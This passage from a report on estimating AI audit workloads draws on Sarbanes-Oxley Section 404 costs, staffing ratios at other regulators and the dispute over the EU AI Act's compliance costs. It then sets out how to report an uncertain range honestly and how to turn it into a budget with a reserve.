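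The estimates grew as companies learned what the work involved. FEI's research manager, Bill Sinnett, told Schwartz that companies had to identify every business process, document how it should work and what could go wrong, and then test all the controls. He suspected they had not realised how much documentation this would take.

But part of the increase may be due to a change in which companies responded. About a fifth of the companies in the January 2004 survey had annual revenue above $5 billion, according to *The costs of compliance*. In March 2005 the average revenue was $5 billion, according to iTnews' *No joy as SOX costs more than estimated*. If the later respondents were larger, the average cost would have risen even if no company had changed its estimate.

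Costs varied greatly with company size. Charles River Associates' *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Costs and Remediation of Deficiencies* (2005) reported an average first-year cost of $7.8 million for a sample of 90 of the 1,000 largest US companies. The four biggest accounting firms commissioned the study and supplied the data, including their own guesses at what their clients had spent internally.

At the other extreme, CFO reported that the consultancy Lord & Benoit put the average cost for companies worth less than $75 million at $78,474, a hundredth as much. Of this, $53,724 was for management's own assessment, well below the SEC's $91,000. Journal of Accountancy's *Spending on SOX* (2008) says the consultancy had data from only 29 small companies, whose costs ranged from $23,000 to $197,000. Lord & Benoit had to infer the auditor's share from larger companies' fees, because small companies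 did not yet need an auditor's attestation.

### How much of the error was a mismatch of scope

The SEC's $91,000 estimate covered only the cost of management's reporting on the controls, as the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee explains in *About That $91,000*. Critics have cited the figure for years as proof that the SEC had no idea what its rules would cost, but the SEC had estimated only the hours that its paperwork would take, as US law requires. It left out the auditor's work under Section 404(b), because that duty came directly from the Act and not from the SEC's rule. It also left out non-labour costs such as software and travel. It excluded the cost of maintaining the controls because a 1977 law already required companies to have them.

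The next table compares the $91,000 with several later figures. The last three rows show costs before the 2007 reforms and come from a survey that SEC staff ran in the winter of 2008–09 (SEC 2009).

| Cost per company | Amount | Multiple of $91,000 |
|---|---|---|
| FEI average, all costs | $4.36 million | 48 |
| FEI average without the auditor's fees | about $3.1 million | 34 |
| Average for companies under both parts of Section 404, without the auditor's fees | about $2.05 million | 23 |
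| Average for companies under Section 404(a) only | $425,000 | 4.7 |
| Median for companies under Section 404(a) only | $111,000 | 1.2 |

Removing the auditor's fees reduces the error from a factor of 48 to a factor of 34. Most of the remaining drop comes from company size, since the companies under Section 404(a) alone were mostly small. The SEC's figure was an average for companies of all sizes, so a fair comparison would probably fall between 4.7 and 23.

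Even that range is too high if Lee is right about the other exclusions, because the surveys did not separate reporting on controls from building and maintaining them. Lee thinks the same calculation today might still give about $91,000, apart from inflation. That may be true for a small company, but companies in FEI's last survey spent 26,758 internal hours on average, while the SEC's first-year figure implies about 575. The SEC's estimate could be right for companies like these only if reporting took about 2% of their hours. So the SEC seems to have underestimated the work by a lot, though by much less than the usual comparison suggests.

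Once somebody publishes a narrow figure, other people use it for broader purposes. AeA, a technology trade group, compared its own estimate of $35 billion for all companies with an initial official projection of $1.25 billion. Accounting Today's *Tech trade group calls for 404 modifications* attributes that projection to Congress, but according to CFO, Congress had made no estimate. The $1.25 billion is almost exactly the SEC's total for management's part alone. The Oxford worksheet could mislead people in the same way, because it counts only the auditors' staff.

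Section 404 shows that a first estimate can be several times too low, and the SEC made at least one other large error. It expected a 2000 disclosure rule to cost at most $49.5 million a year. An industry association later put the cost at $250 million to $450 million, largely because lawyers charged far more per hour than the SEC had assumed. But people remember these two cases because the estimates were so wrong, and accurate compliance estimates rarely get written about. The cases therefore don't show how often first estimates are this far off, so they don't justify multiplying every estimate for an AI audit by 5 or 20.

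### What happened to the costs later

The SEC had assumed that costs would fall by 75% in the second year, the companies in FEI's last survey expected a fall of nearly 40% on average, and the accounting firms in the Charles River Associates study expected 46%.

Costs fell, but more slowly than the SEC had assumed. In 2007 the SEC issued guidance for management and approved a simpler standard for auditors. According to the SEC survey, the average cost for companies subject to both parts of Section 404 fell from $2.87 million before these reforms to $2.33 million after them, and companies expected $2.03 million for the year then in progress. The expected cost was 53% below FEI's average for the first year, four years earlier, although the two surveys covered different companies.

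Costs seem to have been roughly stable since then. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites annual surveys by the consultancy Protiviti in which companies' internal costs stayed fairly flat from 2016 to 2023. In GAO's own sample of 98 companies, audit fees did not change significantly from 2019 to 2023. But auditors and finance executives told GAO that costs had risen. At one company, the auditor's hours for testing controls grew from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fees from about $900,000 to $3 million.

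More than twenty years after the Act, nobody can say exactly what Section 404 costs. Auditors examine the accounts and the controls together and usually charge one fee, and companies use the same software and staff for other purposes. GAO could only look at companies that became subject to the auditor's attestation, and found that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they became subject to it. AI auditors could avoid this problem by recording the hours for each task separately from the first audit onward.

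Costs may fall less for AI audits than they did for Section 404. Much of the first-year work on Section 404 was documentation that companies could reuse, because their accounting processes changed little from year to year. A new AI model may need new tests, so part of the start-up cost could recur with every major release.

### Scaling from other regulators

The second use of the outside view is to ask how many people similar regulators employ. Stein and colleagues did this for several US regimes besides medical devices, scaling each regime's audit staff by revenue to an AI industry of $25 billion. The last column of the table gives the equivalent figures for an industry of $100 billion.

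| Regime | Audit staff | Revenue, $ billion | Staff per $ billion | Published staff for AI at $25 billion | Staff for AI at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 0.36 | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 | about 6,700 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 63 | 28.92 | 600–900 | about 2,900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 0.81 | 13.58 | 250–400 | about 1,400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 185 | 6.54 | 100–200 | about 650 |
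| Telecoms devices | 8 | 34 | 0.24 | under 30 | under 30 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | 161 | 0.19 | under 30 | under 30 |
| Accounting | 2 | 145 | about 0 | under 30 | under 30 |

The estimate for the same AI industry ranges from fewer than 30 staff to as many as 2,000, depending on the audit regime used for comparison. To narrow the range, Stein and colleagues argue that AI should have about as many staff as industries that are similarly critical and concentrated. On their scale from 1 to 3, nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66, aviation 2.43, medical devices 2.29 and power-grid cybersecurity 1.86, while the other three regimes score 1.5 or less. Advanced AI scores 1.7 to 2.86, which rules out the bottom three regimes but none of the top four, leaving a range of 100 to 2,000 staff.

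The highest figure is also the least reliable. Dividing 36 staff by $0.36 billion gives 100 staff per billion dollars, not 66.67, which would raise the estimate for AI to 2,500. More importantly, the $0.36 billion is the nuclear industry's cybersecurity spending, not its revenue. A consistent estimate would multiply the ratio by the AI industry's cybersecurity spending. If that were 2% of $25 billion, or $500 million, the published ratio would give 33 staff instead of about 1,700. The power-grid row has the same problem, and under the same assumption would fall from about 340 staff to 7. Without these two rows, the top of the range is aviation's 600 to 900.

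The lowest figure, by contrast, understates the work. The two people in the accounting row handle board appointments and the budget for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects audit firms. The total excludes both the nonprofit's staff and the private auditors. The auditor whose hours for testing controls reached 8,000 in 2024 used the equivalent of about four full-time people at one company, twice as many as the table shows for the whole country. A near-zero figure in this table therefore means that private firms do the work, and doesn't measure how much work there is.

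### Whether revenue is a sound scaling factor

Replacing the $25 billion with Epoch AI's figure of $30.4 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the start of 2026 raises every estimate by 22%, to about 200 staff for the medical-device ratio and 880 for aviation. At $100 billion, the estimates would be four times the original ones. But an audit of the same models probably wouldn't need four times as many people just because more customers had subscribed.

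Revenue does not seem to determine how many auditors an industry needs. In the table, the number of regulatory staff per billion dollars of revenue varies by a factor of almost 5,000. It differs by a factor of more than four even between medical devices and aviation, two industries where the public body does much of the auditing itself.

Section 404 costs allow a better test because every company faces the same law. The SEC survey found that larger companies paid more in total but less in proportion to their assets. In the Protiviti survey that GAO cites, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million internally, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. If the second group had about ten times the revenue of the first, that difference raised costs by only about 60%. At that rate, quadrupling revenue would raise them by about 30%.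 The medical-device estimate for an AI industry of $100 billion would then fall from 650 staff to about 215.

This applies when the same companies grow. If revenue quadrupled because there were four times as many developers, the number of audits could well quadruple too. Complexity also affects spending. In the same survey, companies with one location spent about $700,000, while those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million.

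The number of audits is therefore a better scaling factor than revenue, and the number of threat models per audit may be better still. For medical devices, an estimator could calculate staff per application and compare a difficult application with an audit of one AI model. Revenue is still useful for judging whether an industry can afford its audits, and figures exist for every industry.

### When the two estimates disagree

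Suppose a bottom-up estimate gives 154 full-time staff for twelve audits a year, as in the sensitivity analysis, and the aviation ratio gives 723. The estimator should not average the two figures yet, because they may measure different things.

First, both figures need the same unit. The estimate of 154 people is based on everyone spending twelve months a year on audits. If leave, training and meetings take up three of those months, the regulator needs 205 people.

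The scope has to match as well. The aviation figure covers only public employees, while the worksheet covers everyone who works on the audit. If private auditors do 40% of the work, the regulator's share is about 123. The aviation figure is almost six times as large as that, up from less than five times before the adjustment. Matching the scope can widen the gap between the figures, but it shows the estimator how large the real disagreement is.

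The next step is to look for causes of the gap. When the top-down figure is higher, the task list may omit work such as following up on earlier findings or inspecting companies between audits. The other regulator may also do work that AI oversight does not need. Aviation inspectors, for example, oversee many airlines, pilots and repair shops, which could explain most of the gap. When the top-down figure is lower, private firms may be doing the work instead of the regulator, as in accounting, or the task list may count the same work twice.

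The medical-device ratio gives 164, which is close to the bottom-up estimate of 123. But results across regimes range from 100 to 2,000, so almost any bottom-up estimate will be close to one of them. An estimator who tried several regimes and reported only the medical-device result would appear to have confirmed the bottom-up estimate. To prevent this, the estimator should choose the reference class, and write down why, before calculating the result.

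Comparing costs can reveal a disagreement that doesn't show up in staff numbers. At $20,000 per person-month, the twelve audits cost about $37 million, or 0.15% of $25 billion. The large companies in the Charles River Associates study spent about 0.1% of revenue on Section 404 in the first year, including the cost of their own work. Their auditors' fees were only about 0.024% of revenue, so by this comparison the AI audits would be about six times as expensive. The difference could be reasonable, since the auditors would have to test a new technology for serious dangers, but the estimator should be able to say which tasks account for it.

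If a gap remains that nobody can explain, Kahneman and Tversky's formula can combine the figures. It works better on logarithms when the quantities differ by large factors. With a correlation of 0.5, combining 123 staff with the aviation figure gives about 300, and combining 123 with the medical-device figure gives about 140. The choice between aviation and medical devices still changes the answer by a factor of two, and the correlation is a guess. A regulator could instead plan for a range that includes both estimates, hire for the lower one, and revise the plan after the first few audits. US agencies have to update their paperwork estimates every three years, which would be too slow for AI.

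## How to report a range honestly

An estimate can be honest and still turn out wrong. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, finds a useful standard in American accounting rules. Under these rules, an inexact estimate can still represent a value faithfully if the accountant clearly describes it as an estimate, explains the method and its limits, and applies a suitable method without mistakes. The same standard suits audit estimates, because the people who use them usually haven't seen the calculation.

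### A bad and a good statement of the same estimate

With moderate dependence, the simulation of the four largest tasks in the Oxford worksheet gave a range of about 60 to 370 person-months. Here is a bad way to report it:

> Experts estimate that an AI audit takes 60 to 370 person-months.

A good statement is longer:

> Testing one new general-purpose model before release would take auditors about 150 person-months, with an 80 per cent range of 60 to 370. The average, about 190, is the figure to multiply by the number of audits to get a total. The estimate covers expert red-teaming, tests of the model's tendencies, and studies of its users and its effects on society. It leaves out the rest of the audit (14 to 57 person-months), computing, and the developer's own staff. Eleven people from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits supplied the range for each task in the first half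 of 2024. Nobody has compared their ranges with real audits. The estimators added the tasks by simulation, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the person-months for each task. The range would be 90 to 315 if the tasks were uncorrelated, and 40 to 400 if they were perfectly correlated. The estimate depends most on the number of threats and the auditors' access to the model, and poor access might double the figures. The estimators will revise the range when the client settles the threats, after the first pilot, or when a model shows an ability that no existing test covers, and in any case within a year.

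The table lists what a reader can recover from the good statement, and what can go wrong without it.

| Information | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | A reader takes person-months for calendar months |
| Scope and exclusions | A ministry funds the tests and has no money for computing |
| Date | Someone in 2027 applies a 2024 figure to models that the experts had never seen |
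| Confidence level | A planner takes 370 for the maximum, when one audit in ten should exceed it |
| Middle value | A reader uses the midpoint, 215, although the true figure has about a 70% chance of being lower |
| Who estimated, and how | Nobody can tell measured hours from guesses, or see what the estimators stood to gain |
| Dependence | A second estimator adds up the same tasks, gets 40 to 400, and suspects a mistake |
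| Most important assumptions | The client doesn't know that settling the threats would narrow the range |
| Triggers for revision | The figure stays in use after its assumptions have failed |

The first sentence of the good statement contains the scope, the unit, the middle value and both ends of the range, because many people will repeat only that sentence. Listing every source of doubt as well would be a mistake. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* warns that a long list of uncertainties doesn't necessarily help policymakers, and advises scientists to work out which ones matter for the decision.

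Stein and colleagues provide much of this information. Besides the unit, date and confidence level, they report where their eleven respondents worked: three at AI companies, three in regulators' audit teams, two at academic institutions and three at nonprofits that audit AI. They give no middle values and do not discuss dependence. In a note, they invite readers to contact them for newer estimates, but don't say what would make the old ones obsolete.

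### Four ways a range can mislead

False precision is the easiest fault to spot. "58.3 to 369.7 person-months" is no better supported than "60 to 370", because a different assumption about dependence can move the low end to anywhere between 40 and 90. Single figures and ranges narrower than the evidence allows are also falsely precise.

Other ranges are too wide to guide a decision. For example, the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* put the staff needed to enforce the EU's AI Act at 1 to 25 full-time equivalents per member state, or 27 to 675 across all 27 states. If the spread mostly reflects the difference between small and large countries, separate figures for each would be more useful. But whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. A regulator who already has staff for 400 person-months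 can use a range of 60 to 370 person-months as it is.

A range can also hide a choice of scope. If the client hasn't decided whether the audit will cover three threats or eleven, the estimator should give a separate range for each scope instead of a single range of 60 to 370.

A range is shaded by interest when the estimator has moved, narrowed or widened it to suit somebody. *Fostering trustworthy information* counts both hiding uncertainty and strategically magnifying it as irresponsible. Shading is the hardest of these faults to detect, because an honest pessimist and an evaluator seeking a larger grant could both write "200 to 900".

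### Who gains from a high or a low figure

| Who | When a high figure helps | When a low figure helps |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Applying for grants or public money | Bidding for a contract |
| AI company | Arguing that audits are too burdensome | Negotiating the fee |
| Official | Asking for more staff | Seeking approval for a new audit duty |

Auditors and the organisations they audit can each gain from either a high or a low figure, so readers need to know who made an estimate and what it was for. Nine of the eleven Oxford respondents worked for organisations that conduct audits or would undergo them. That is a reason to report the answers separately by type of employer, though it doesn't show that the respondents biased their answers.

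Estimators can also have a motive to make the range narrow, wherever it is centered. Manski quotes the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who observed in 1963 that statistical offices defend their figures too strongly because doubts could endanger their funding from Congress. Stein and colleagues describe pressures on auditors that could also affect estimates. A private auditor chosen by the company may want repeat business, and a regulator's employee may hope for a job at one of the companies.

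Several practices guard against shading. Estimators can publish the range for each task, so that critics can replace one figure and recalculate the total. They can also disclose who paid for the estimate. A regulator can ask an evaluator and a developer to estimate the same precisely defined job, because their interests often conflict. An independent reviewer can examine the estimate before publication. The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board does this, and its first opinion on the AI Act's impact assessment was negative. In the long run, the best guard is to compare each estimator's ranges with the resources the audits actually used, since consistent shading would eventually show.

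### The dispute over the EU AI Act's costs

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and most of its requirements apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as assessing students. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of complying in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission, which had proposed the law. One estimate was that compliance could add 17% to the cost of investing in AI.

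That July the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a much-quoted estimate based on this study. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the study team's September reply, says that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by the highest estimate of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. But the study had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. The 17% also applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and most would meet some of them as part of normal business.

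If €31 billion is 17% of all AI investment, total investment over the five years is about €182 billion.

| Assumption | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 17% of all AI investment | €31 billion |
| 17% of the 35% that Mueller called high-risk | €10.9 billion |
| 17% of the 10% that the study assumed | €3.1 billion |
| The same, if companies already do half of what the law requires | €1.6 billion |

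The second row is only a rough guide, because Mueller's 35% was a share of economic sectors by value. CEPS objected that the draft law covered only particular uses within those sectors. Even this broad definition gives about a third of the published figure.

The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. It estimated that compliance would cost a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, excluding verification. Mueller's figure is 62 times the upper end of that cost range.

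Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a typical small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. The study had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a quality management system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS suspects that Mueller added a year's maintenance to the upper setup figure, which gives €401,400. The lower figure would have given €264,400, and a company that already had such a system would pay much less. Commission staff left this cost out of their assessment entirely. They called including it "misleading" because most AI companies already had such systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

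Both sides had an interest in the result. The Commission wanted its law passed, and the study's authors were defending work they had done for the Commission. Tech Monitor describes the Center's parent organisation as pro-industry, and The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) advised readers to check the board members of such think tanks. Knowing these interests may help readers decide where to look for mistakes, but applying the 17% to all AI would have been wrong whoever did it.

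Mueller had a stronger case about the share of high-risk systems, which he said the whole debate depended on. The study acknowledged that the true share was unknown and would depend on the law's definition of high risk, in a passage quoted by Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament. Lawmakers had not yet settled that definition. A table of costs for shares of 5%, 10%, 15% and 35% would have shown them how their choice affected the cost, and made it harder for anyone to present one case as the cost of the law.

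Instead, people repeated the upper figures without their conditions. The headline of ITIF's *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021) converts the €31 billion to dollars. DataGuidance is a legal information service with no obvious stake in the dispute, but its notice *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* described the 17% as a share of total AI investment. Much later, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* still had the number in its title, although its text cites an industry estimate of €3.3 billion a year for the AI Act.

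Low figures can also be quoted without their conditions, as the SEC's $91,000 was. The caveats to the study's 17% figure were in a separate section, so they were easy to omit when quoting it. Stating the conditions with the number would have been safer, as in "17% for a company that meets none of the requirements, in the roughly 10% of AI that is high-risk".

The estimates also had no trigger for revision. In 2025 the European Commission warned that delays in setting up national authorities and technical standards could significantly raise compliance costs. Anyone still using the 2021 range should have updated it then.

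### Whether ranges cost trust

Officials often worry that a range will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, another saw the figure with a range, and the rest saw the figure with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

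| | Figure only | With a range | With a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two columns were not statistically significant. Across the first four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no clear effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. People's prior views on immigration did not affect their reactions to uncertainty about migration figures. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and some also saw the range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as those who did not see it.

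Most of these ranges were much narrower than those for audits. But in one experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, an almost 13-fold spread. Their trust in the number fell when they saw the range alone, but did not fall significantly when they saw the range together with the 116,000. This is a good reason to include a middle value.

A larger study mostly confirmed these results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about the share of older COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care. The share was given as 17%, with a range of 10% to 34%. Including the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and did not significantly affect trust in the source. A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, included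 forecasts of deaths, which are more like audit estimates. Giving a range of 371 to 1,081 deaths a day had no significant effect on either kind of trust.

However, Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews research in which 25% to 49% of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. These experiments also tested members of the public rating a statistic, and a finance minister who has to pay for the upper figure may react differently.

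Leaving out a range can lead to a greater loss of trust later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) had 328 people in the UK read an imaginary announcement about a vaccine. Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective, and half that it was 50% to 70% effective. Both groups trusted the official equally. They then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%, and those who had read the single figure lost more trust, although 40% was outside the range as well. The range may not account for the whole difference, because the announcement that gave it also explained why a more precise figure was impossible. Since ranges for new kinds of work often miss the true figure, an evaluator has good reason to give the range and explain it.

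### Whether ranges paralyse decisions

Another objection is that a client needs one number. The econometrician Jerry Hausman made this objection to Manski at a conference in 1988. In 2010 a former director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what proposed US laws will cost, said that Congress would be highly displeased to see uncertainty in the CBO's predictions.

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. In 2017, for example, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) predicted that a health-care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged the uncertainty in words but gave no range. Manski suggests that the CBO also report the 10th and 90th percentiles, an 80 per cent range, and keep a single figure where the federal accounts require one.

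Manski finds little evidence that people in general can't cope with uncertainty. His stronger argument is that someone who treats a prediction as certain has no reason to gather more information or hedge against being wrong. A regulator who was sure that the tests take exactly 150 person-months would have no reason to pay for a pilot, or for a retainer like the one in the staged contract.

Single figures have uses, as Manski accepts. Considering every possibility takes effort, which may not be worthwhile when one outcome is very likely and little is at stake. People also need agreed figures for accounts and payments. An audit contract needs a price, for instance, but the parties can choose it from a range.

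*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a paper on the methods of the EU's food safety authority, explains how scientists can give an unqualified answer to officials who want to hear only whether something is safe. The officials must first define how much certainty they require. Similarly, a minister might ask whether $5.4 million is enough for the tests. That pays for 270 person-months at $20,000 each, so the answer is yes if the minister accepts a one-in-five chance of needing more.

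### From a range to a budget with a reserve

Once the client has chosen a confidence level, the rest of the budget follows in a few steps. For the four large tasks:

1. Give the audit's manager a working budget near the middle of the range, 150 person-months or $3 million.
2. Hold another 120 person-months, or $2.4 million, as a reserve that somebody other than the manager controls. This brings the total to 270, for 80% confidence.
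3. Write down in advance what releases the reserve, such as late access or a test that needs rebuilding, and what the auditor will do if it runs out.

If the manager controlled all 270 person-months from the start, the work might expand to fill them. Computing needs its own range and reserve because it can cost more than the staff.

A regulator with many audits can hold one reserve for all of them. For twelve audits with unrelated overruns, a shared reserve of about 430 person-months above the average would give 80% confidence for the year, while separate reserves would total about 950. Because some errors affect every audit, the regulator should start with a larger shared reserve and reduce it as results come in.

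### Why auditors should publish what each audit took

The figures needed to improve these estimates are hard to find even in older industries. Stein and colleagues wanted to compare average audit costs across the industries they studied but could not get the data, so they judged costs by how invasive the tests were.

A few records could improve an estimate considerably. Suppose five auditors report that red-teaming took 48, 70, 35, 110 and 60 person-months. The average of the logarithms corresponds to about 60 person-months, and their standard deviation is 0.428. With so few cases, an 80 per cent range for the next audit needs a multiplier of 1.533 instead of the usual 1.2816, and an allowance for error in the average itself:

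f = e^(1.533 × 0.428 × √(1 + 1/5)) ≈ 2.05

The range runs from 60 ÷ 2.05 to 60 × 2.05, or about 29 to 123 person-months, compared with the Oxford experts' range of 10 to 100. Data from five invoices would have reduced the ratio of the upper figure to the lower one from 10 to about 4, and shown that the experts' upper figure was too low. The calculation assumes that the next audit resembles the first five, so the records have to describe the work done in each audit as well as the hours.

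A useful record would give the original range for each task, the hours worked by the auditors and the developer's staff, and the dates access began. It would also list the tokens used, the model, and the tokens' normal price, even if the developer supplied them for free.

Hours alone can mislead when the budget was fixed, because an auditor who stops when the money runs out will always report effort close to the budget, making the estimate look accurate. The record therefore needs to list the work left undone, such as the analyses that the investigators at OpenAI had no time to read. It also needs to include audits that ended early, because these may well have the worst overruns.

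Evaluators may not want competitors to see how they price their work, and developers may object to publishing details of their security tests. A regulator could collect the full records in confidence, combine them across several audits, and publish the hours and computing used for each type of task. Independent estimators could then check new ranges against past results without learning which company an audit covered.
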